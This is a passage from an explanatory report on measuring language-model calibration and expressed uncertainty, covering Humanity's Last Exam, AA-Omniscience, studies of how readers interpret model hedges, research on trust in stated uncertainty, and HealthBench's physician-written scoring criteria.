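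Contributors first had to try each question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and human reviewers chose the final set from those. The low scores at release were therefore partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

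The filter can also make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the ordinary questions for which it states 90% confidence. If an examiner keeps only those it got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero, while its stated confidence is still 90%. Matta and colleagues make the general point that a model with no calibration error overall will still have some on the questions it answers wrongly.

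### The confidence prompt and the calibration error

The HLE prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as judge, then compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence score. If the response has no score, the judge records 100%. A model that replied "I don't know" without a percentage would therefore be scored as wrong with 100% confidence.

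From these figures, Phan and colleagues compute the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

The bins and symbols are the same as in the formula for expected calibration error, but squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence on 90 of them and gets 9 right, then states 40% on the other 10 and gets 3 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.85 and 0.10, so the RMS calibration error is √(0.9 × 0.7225 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 81%. This error and the model's overall accuracy of 12% are typical of the results at release.

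| Model at release | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it had always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97.3% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82% | 93.4% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | 73% | 91.5% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 80% | 86.6% |

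The last column, 100 minus the accuracy, is the score a model would have received if it had claimed complete certainty every time. Most of these models did only slightly better.

The question filter explains little of this. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were used to filter the questions, and their calibration errors average 86%, compared with 80.5% for the other four models. The filter may have affected those four too, since different models tend to fail on similar questions, but they were still far too confident.

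Phan and colleagues describe confident wrong answers as a sign of hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) objects that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error, while one that got every answer right with 0% confidence would have an error of 100%. This is true of the metric, but neither example resembles the models of January 2025. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, which is possible only if its average confidence was above 75%, so it must have given many wrong answers with high confidence.

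### Has calibration improved?

The table below gives results from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard as it stood in December 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it had always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-placed model | 54.8% | 39% | 45.2% |
| Second-placed model | 46.5% | 20% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 55.7% |
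| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 63.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 75.6% |

Calibration errors are much lower than when the exam was released, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often has fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about. The top-ranked model's error is only 6 points below what it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. For GPT-4o in January 2025, the gap was 8 points.

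The second-placed model is an exception. Its accuracy is almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but its calibration error is 20%, compared with 51%. A model's average confidence can't exceed the sum of its accuracy and its RMS error, so this model's average confidence was at most 66.5%. Calibration in Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro also improved by more than their accuracy explains. Calibration can therefore improve separately from accuracy, but it hasn't done so in every leading model.

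Even a calibration error of 20% doesn't show that the confidence figures are useful for deciding which answers to check, since a model that always states the same figure can also be well calibrated. The AUROC would help to show whether they are, but the leaderboard doesn't report it.

Calibration results are harder to find for the newest models. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but gives no calibration error. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) has switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October it reported accuracies of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 80.2% in November. These scores were also reported without calibration errors, so they don't show how well the confidence of the strongest models of late 2026 matches their accuracy.

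Artificial Analysis breaks accuracy down by question type. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning questions and 58% on knowledge questions. With a gap this large, its calibration could also differ between the two types.

### When the answer key is wrong

HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The difficulty filter made this riskier, because when a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model ever matched one, all 3,500 would have passed the filter and made up more than a quarter of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers.

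In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions were likely to be wrong. Phan and colleagues ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several experts checked each question and its author could reply. Experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of questions. This rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which Phan and colleagues say is closer to FutureHouse's method. Their estimate for the whole exam is 15.4%.

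Much of the difference between 18% and 30% may therefore come from how each team counted doubtful cases. Disagreement with the answer key doesn't prove an error, because some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which an outside expert may be unable to confirm from the literature. But that is also a weakness in an answer key, since nobody else can easily check it.

Errors in the answer key make a model look overconfident as well as less accurate. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and answers 80 correctly. If the key is wrong on 15 questions, about 12 of the model's correct answers will be marked wrong. Its measured accuracy then falls to about 68%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears to have a calibration error of about 12 percentage points.

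Wrong answer keys hardly mattered when the benchmark was released. Even if GPT-4o had been right on every question with a disputed key, its error would still have been over 70%. Wrong keys matter more now because errors are smaller. They could account for up to about 15 of the 39 points of error for the top model on the leaderboard.

Several teams have since worked on the answer key. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a checked and revised version, with a separate set of questions whose answers remain in dispute, and measures how errors in the original bias accuracy and calibration. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, which it updates with feedback from users and outside experts. According to Scale Labs, the September 2026 version also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Better keys should lower a model's calibration error, while harder questions tend to raise it, so a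 change in the score between versions is hard to interpret.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

HLE gives "I don't know" the same zero for accuracy as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that most evaluations do the same. Since a guess can gain a mark but not lose one, a model scores best by always answering. HLE also measures calibration error, which discourages confident guessing to some extent, but Scale Labs ranks the models by accuracy.

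Kalai and colleagues propose deducting marks for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is:

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is positive, and so better than abstaining, when $p > k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner sets $k/(1+k) = t$, which gives a penalty of $k = t/(1-t)$.

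| Break-even confidence | Penalty for an error | Expected score for a model with a 70% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B declines 40, gets 50 right and gets 10 wrong. Model A has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores 20 and model B scores 40. With a penalty of 3 points, model A scores −60 and model B scores 20.

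The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be for the user. Someone checking a drug dose may want an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 99%, which means a penalty of 99, while someone looking for ideas to investigate might accept 50%. The prompt has to state the rule because the model needs the penalty to determine whether answering is worthwhile.

This method scores the model's decision to answer or abstain, so it works even if the model is bad at stating its confidence as a number. But with a single threshold, such as a break-even point of 50%, the examiner can't distinguish a model that is 51% sure from one that is 99% sure, because both should answer.

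### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis uses this kind of scoring in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions that models answer in their own words and without tools. The AA-Omniscience Index gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then scales the total to between −100 and 100. The break-even confidence is therefore 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, as would one with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 48.

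The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a rate of 4.2% for a then-unreleased Google model, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss describes the model as hallucinating on 4.2% of factual questions, but the rate leaves out the questions it got right. If its accuracy was 45%, it gave wrong answers to about 2.3% of all questions.

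The hallucination rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a rate of 80%, although it is wrong on only 8% of questions. A model that answers no questions has a rate of 0%. Both rates are hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The confidence a model needs for answering to improve its expected score therefore depends on the model. If a model has 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, answering one more question helps only if its chance of being right is above about 67%. For a model with the same hallucination rate but 20% accuracy, the break-even point is about 48%. The threshold is higher for the more accurate model because it has fewer questions that it didn't answer correctly,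 so each new error raises its hallucination rate more.

The October announcement doesn't include separate results for science or health. A model could score 48 overall and still judge poorly when to abstain on medical questions, so separate results would be more useful here than the total.

Artificial Analysis now applies the same approach to HLE, using a version of the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions with an added option to decline. Models no longer have to guess, but declining is easier when it is a listed option than when a model must recognise for itself that it has no good answer.

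### Does this work for long answers?

HLE and AA-Omniscience grade one short answer, but a user who asks about a treatment usually gets several paragraphs. Müller and colleagues tested whether confidence signals remain reliable when the model writes out long reasoning. Their 685,000 responses cover seven sets of questions, from simple arithmetic to graduate-level science. Responses to the hardest set, GPQA, averaged about 2,400 tokens.

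Müller and colleagues first looked at short responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so when it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, that letter's probability can serve as its confidence. Most models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Some reasoning models, such as gpt-oss and Magistral, had the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better and often considered several options before choosing. The team suspects that differences in training explain this, but couldn't test it without access to the companies' training methods.

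For the long responses, they compared four signals:

| Signal | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model gives the probability that its answer is right | Mostly a few high numbers, unrelated to accuracy in instruction-trained models |
| True-or-false check | The model labels its answer true or false, and the probability of "true" is the confidence | Often close to 100%, whether right or wrong |
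| Claim-conditioned probability | A program multiplies confidence scores for the individual tokens | Close to zero for long responses |
| Agreement | The model answers ten times, and the share of matching answers is the confidence | Closely related to accuracy |

The third signal fails because it depends more on the length of the response than on whether the response is right. Even if a model is 99.9% confident in each token, multiplying those confidences across 2,400 tokens gives about 9%.

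Recalibration can't make a model's confidence informative if that confidence barely varies. A developer can subtract 20 points if a model's confidence is consistently 20 points too high, but if its confidence is 95% for right and wrong answers alike, no adjustment will separate them. Müller and colleagues therefore distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence.

In Matta and colleagues' test of a Qwen model, agreement also had a lower RMS calibration error than stated confidence, at 25% compared with 78%. The model often gave several different answers to the same question and stated nearly 100% confidence in each, so its confidence in them added up to about 600% on average, when it should have added up to 100%.

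Confidence measured by agreement can also be inconsistent. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, then gave the model the answer to the first step and asked only the second. Confidence should have risen or stayed the same because the task was easier, but it fell on 31% of questions. Measuring agreement across ten answers also costs about ten times as much as generating one, and the method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Müller and colleagues add that agreement is unreliable for ambiguous questions, where different answers may all be reasonable.

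The bigger obstacle is that the benchmark's grader checks only the option or number at the end of each long response and ignores the quality of the explanation. An answer about a treatment may contain ten separate claims, and then it isn't clear what a single confidence figure refers to. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a perfectly calibrated figure could be 95%, the expected share of correct claims, or about 60%, the chance that all ten are correct.

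A developer could avoid this problem by splitting the answer into atomic facts and estimating confidence in each. The program would then have to match claims that mean the same thing across ten differently worded answers. Müller and colleagues say this matching is easy for multiple-choice and numerical answers but difficult for open-ended ones. Their results are good evidence for using agreement when a scientific question has one checkable result, but only suggestive evidence for using it on a general explanation.

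### Questions that science hasn't settled

HLE accepts only questions with known answers, so an answer of "I don't know" always reflects a gap in the model's own knowledge. The exam therefore can't test whether a model recognises questions that nobody can yet answer. Measuring agreement between a model's repeated answers can't test this either, since a model may answer "yes" ten times to a question that researchers are still debating.

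SCiPS-QA, which Bajpai and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to test for this. It has 742 yes-or-no questions on complex scientific topics, some of which have no established answer. Most of the open-weight models they tested did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo, although Llama-3-70B was competitive with it. GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers often convinced human evaluators. The models are now old, and a test of this kind needs regular updates, because once researchers settle a question, an answer key that still lists it as open will penalise a model for giving the right answer.

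## How readers interpret a model's expressions of uncertainty

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam state their confidence as a percentage because the prompt asks for one. In ordinary use, chatbots mostly express uncertainty in words, if at all, and readers have to judge from the wording how much to rely on an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

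### Readers' estimates and the model's internal confidence

For each answer, the team compared the model's internal confidence with a reader's estimate of the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, the internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. On trivia questions, the team asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". Readers saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer.

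GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 adults in the United States each read 40 explanations that the models had written without instructions on how confident to sound.

The calibration gap is the difference between readers' calibration error (ECE) and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROCs, which measures how much worse readers are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

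| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers | Calibration gap | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling which answers were right. The models' internal confidence was a fairly good indicator of which answers were right, but little of that information reached the reader.

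GPT-4o mini's readers were more overconfident than the model itself, scoring 0.084 against the model's 0.008 on a measure related to ECE that counts only overconfidence. The calibration gap for this model looks negligible because ECE also counts underconfidence, and the model's internal confidence tended to be too low.

The choice of questions may also have widened the calibration gap. The team picked questions that covered the whole range of the model's internal confidence, so it left out many easy ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The discrimination gap is better evidence of a problem, because readers can judge which answers are more likely to be right without knowing how hard the questions are overall.

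Readers had little knowledge of their own to judge the model's answers by. They answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers matched the model's. When the answers differed, readers were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Readers who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

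In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Some contained only that statement, in about 9 words. Others also gave reasons, either briefly (typically 24 to 34 words in all) or at length (64 to 115). Each person saw a mix of these versions on different questions, and the team assigned the versions without regard to the model's internal confidence.

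Readers' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement, with no reliable difference. Longer explanations therefore raise readers' confidence much as expressions of certainty do, and a benchmark that counts only hedges would miss this effect.

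The team then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule was "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording already matched this rule.

| Model | Readers' ECE: default → matched | Readers' AUROC: default → matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 → 0.150 | 0.589 → 0.694 |
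| PaLM 2 | 0.291 → 0.225 | 0.602 → 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 → 0.111 | 0.593 → 0.689 |

Matched wording narrowed both gaps for all three models. The table probably overstates the benefit, because the team chose the cut-off points that gave the best results. Across all the cut-off points they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an average ECE of 0.203 and an average AUROC of 0.649, both still better than with the default explanations.

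Readers' own answers didn't improve, because a warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them the correct answer. Outside the experiment they could look it up, but the study didn't test whether they would.

Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. Asked about a cart that hits another and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts' velocities might differ before and after the collision, and gave momentum as the correct answer instead. A developer who wants a model's wording to match its confidence has to check that its explanations don't contain made-up reasons for doubt.

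The method also depends on the model having a useful internal signal of uncertainty. In many of the newer models that Müller and colleagues tested, the probability of the chosen answer letter was not a useful signal, so agreement between repeated answers may be a better basis for wording the uncertainty.

### Can models choose the right words?

Steyvers and colleagues chose the wording for the models. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instead tested how consistently models choose their own, without requiring them to use words as people do. Readers could in principle learn what a model meant by "perhaps" if it wrote the word only when it was 90% confident.

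The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. It measured a model's confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 80%. The study then averaged this figure over all the sentences that contained a given hedge.

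The average confidence associated with a hedge predicted the confidence associated with new sentences from the same set of questions fairly well, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set, typical errors grew to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. One reason is that, in most of the models, the same hedge tended to go with lower confidence on the sets where the model was less accurate.

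Different hedges also expressed nearly the same level of confidence. Within a set of questions, the average confidence for each hedge typically varied by only 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model. If a model's hedges average 80% confidence, a spread of 8% is about 6 percentage points, so a reader learns little from whether the model wrote "probably" or "possibly".

Most models' expressions ranked in a similar order from one set to the next, largely because unhedged sentences usually ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. The prompt asked for brief answers with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results may not apply to long scientific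 explanations.

A model that uses uncertainty phrases consistently will still mislead people if they interpret those phrases differently from the model. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024, a preprint since published in *npj Complexity*) compared the probabilities that models attached to 17 phrases with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

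Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, illustrates the risk with a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance and a reader who takes it to mean 65%. These figures are only an example, although the article's headline presents them as true of chatbots in general.

Tang and colleagues also tested the reverse task, choosing a phrase to fit some data. In one question, they gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would be below 99. The options ran from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency but fell well short of perfect on most of them. Having it reason step by step clearly helped on only one measure.

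*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports more encouraging results for newer models. It tested how 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, interpret 11 expressions of uncertainty, and compared their answers with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but assigned somewhat higher probabilities to most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about 50%.

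The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tang and colleagues tested each phrase for statistically significant differences, while Petridis and colleagues emphasise the overall pattern. A model can follow that pattern closely and still be several points off on most words. Readers also vary in how they interpret these words, as Budescu and colleagues' experiments showed, so a model that matched the average reader exactly would still mislead many people.

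If an automated benchmark uses a model to convert hedges into numbers, it could record different levels of stated confidence for two answers with the same hedge because one is right and the other wrong. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that 7 of 10 models assigned numbers to uncertainty phrases much as people do. But the numbers depended on whether the statement was true, and this effect was much stronger in models than in people.

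### What hedging costs

Developers may worry that readers will distrust a model that admits uncertainty. The best evidence comes from research on news and statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the combined effects of the four experiments in standard deviations.

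| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and had no reliable effect on their trust in its source. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

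The two statements differ in precision as well as in whether they use numbers or words. The range shows how far off the figure could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess. The results therefore don't show that a more specific phrase, such as "probably within 5%", would reduce trust as much.

As van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who hadn't realised that a figure was uncertain have good reason to trust it somewhat less once they know. A loss of trust in the source is harder to justify, since the source has only disclosed the uncertainty.

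*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. On a seven-point scale, a range lowered the perceived trustworthiness of a hospitalisation rate by 0.15 points, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

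However, ranges may reduce trust less partly because readers notice them less. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range around the number of daily deaths didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make the number seem less certain either. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. Adding the word "estimated" didn't make the figure seem uncertain. A benchmark that gave credit for every hedge would therefore reward a model for using words that don't convey uncertainty to readers.

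Hedged messages may also reach fewer people. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed 2.16 million posts about research findings on Twitter (now X). They used a language model to score how uncertain each post sounded. Posts that were one standard deviation more uncertain than the same user's other posts received about 4% fewer retweets. Users whose posts were, on average, one standard deviation more uncertain than other users' posts received about 10% fewer.

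These are only correlations, so the team also ran an experiment. ChatGPT wrote a certain and an uncertain version of ten posts, and 292 people each read one version of every post. Willingness to share was 0.22 standard deviations lower for the uncertain versions than for the certain ones, and trust was 0.39 lower. But the experiment had no neutral version for comparison. One original post reported that a study "shows" a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of protein. In the certain version the study "unequivocally demonstrates" the effect, and in the uncertain version it "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially" have it. People therefore preferred overstatement to heavy hedging, but the experiment didn't measure how a single well-chosen "may" affects trust or willingness to share.

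Retweets matter less when a model answers one person privately, but the preference behind them could still affect how models write. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be one reason models' explanations sound too sure, because people tend to choose longer, more detailed explanations. If people also prefer confident explanations, training on their preferences will teach models to leave out expressions of uncertainty. Some AI judges also penalise hedges, which would push training in the same direction.

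### Should a benchmark score the sentence or the belief it produces?

Suppose a model calls 100 of its answers "likely" to be right, and 70 of them are. Its wording is correct on the IPCC's scale, where "likely" means at least 66%. But readers who take the word to mean 55% will be underconfident in those answers by 15 percentage points, and readers who take it to mean 80% will be overconfident by 10. A benchmark that scores only the model's wording would miss both errors, so detecting them requires measuring readers' beliefs.

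Scoring the sentence is inexpensive and repeatable, and it shows a developer what to change. It also doesn't penalize a model when a reader misreads an accurate description of the evidence. But readers respond to more than hedges. A long, detailed explanation can make them too confident even if it contains a suitable "probably", and only a test with readers would reveal this.

Steyvers and colleagues' experiments show how to test whether readers interpret a model's uncertainty correctly. People estimate the chance that each answer is right, and the benchmark reports the expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of their estimates. Measuring trust would be a poor substitute, because a model could raise it just by sounding certain. A test of scientific answers would also need to ask readers separately how strong they think the evidence is, because they may correctly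 believe that a model has summarised the research accurately and still not realise that the research is weak.

A score based on readers' beliefs should only supplement a check of the sentence against the evidence. A model could improve its belief score by writing longer explanations when its internal confidence is high, which would steer readers towards the right level of confidence without giving them a reason for it. And because readers barely react to the width of a range, the score might hardly distinguish an accurate range from one that is half as wide as it should be. Reader tests are also expensive, so a benchmark could check the wording of every answer and test a sample on readers.

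The results would apply only to readers like those in the test. Steyvers and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects. Kerr and colleagues found that a verbal statement of uncertainty affected how uncertain a number seemed more in the US and the UK than in France. Language matters too, since Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4's figure for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts. A medical benchmark should score patients and doctors separately, because an average could look good if patients were too confident and doctors not confident enough.

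## HealthBench and physician-written criteria

Medical raters can also judge an answer by what might happen to a patient who follows it. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues had clinicians rate answers from Med-PaLM, a medical model from Google, on 12 axes. Two covered how severe and how likely any harm would be. One covered whether the answer agreed with the scientific consensus, opposed it, or dealt with a matter that had none. Six concerned signs of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The rest covered content that didn't belong, missing content, and bias, meaning information that would be wrong for a particular group of patients. Five people without medical training separately rated how helpful each answer was and how well it addressed the question.

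The axes came from earlier work on language models in clinical settings and from interviews and focus groups with clinicians in the UK, the US and India. They therefore reflect clinical practice more than research on how the public understands science, on which the climate framework was mainly based.

The clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers to agree with the consensus, compared with 61.9% for Flan-PaLM, the general model it was built on, and 92.9% for answers written by clinicians. They thought 5.8% of Med-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 29.7% for Flan-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians. Only one clinician rated each answer, so agreement between raters could not be measured.

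In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), published five months later, physicians compared answers from Med-PaLM 2 with answers from other physicians. They judged the physician's answer more harmful in 41.8% of comparisons and the model's in 6.4%, and rated the rest as ties. Because raters already preferred the model, broad rating questions like these could no longer show much about what a model still got wrong.

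### How HealthBench computes a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, each with criteria written for it. According to *Medmarks* (2026), language models generated most of the conversations from scenarios that physicians had listed. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that others came from people trying to make models fail. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

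Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A positive criterion describes something a good answer does, and a negative one describes a fault. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as the AI judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the point value of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator includes only the positive points.

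In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example answer from Dr. Info, their company's medical assistant. In the example, a user reports that a patient with haemophilia has falling blood pressure and a joint bleed that hasn't stopped after an infusion of clotting factor.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
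| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earns −3 of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. If it had opened by telling the user to get emergency help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68, because it missed 10 points and lost another 10 for leaving out that advice.

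Ravichandran and colleagues would record this score as zero, because they clip each conversation's score to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging (early clipping). OpenAI seems to clip only the average (late clipping). *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical models, describes late clipping as the rule for HealthBench's successor. OpenAI also reported a score of exactly 0.0 for GPT-4o on 1,000 hard conversations, which under early clipping would mean the model earned almost nothing on any of them. If a model scores −0.12 on one conversation and 0.60 on another, its average is 0.24 with late clipping and 0.30 with early clipping. Early clipping therefore scores a dangerous answer no lower than a useless one, and scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

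### The five axes

Every criterion carries a tag for one of five axes:

| Axis | What its criteria cover |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, agreement with current clinical knowledge, and signalling uncertainty where the evidence is unclear |
| Completeness | All the essential information, including risks and next steps |
| Communication quality | Clear structure and wording at a suitable technical level |
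| Context awareness | Response to the user's role, region and earlier messages, with clarifying questions when needed |
| Instruction following | The requested format and the part of the question the user asked about |

In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is losing oxygen. Two criteria apply, each worth 5 points. The completeness criterion requires an early, clear emergency referral, and the context awareness criterion requires a relevant answer without unnecessary questions. The answer meets only the second, so it scores 0 for completeness, 1 for context awareness and 0.5 overall.

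The communication quality axis in HealthBench corresponds to presentational quality in the climate framework. HealthBench's accuracy axis also covers how an answer conveys uncertainty, so a low score could mean that a model gets facts wrong or that it presents doubtful findings as settled. The climate framework scores these two faults separately. HealthBench doesn't require models to give a confidence figure, so it can't measure numerical calibration.

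### Uncertainty that a question could resolve

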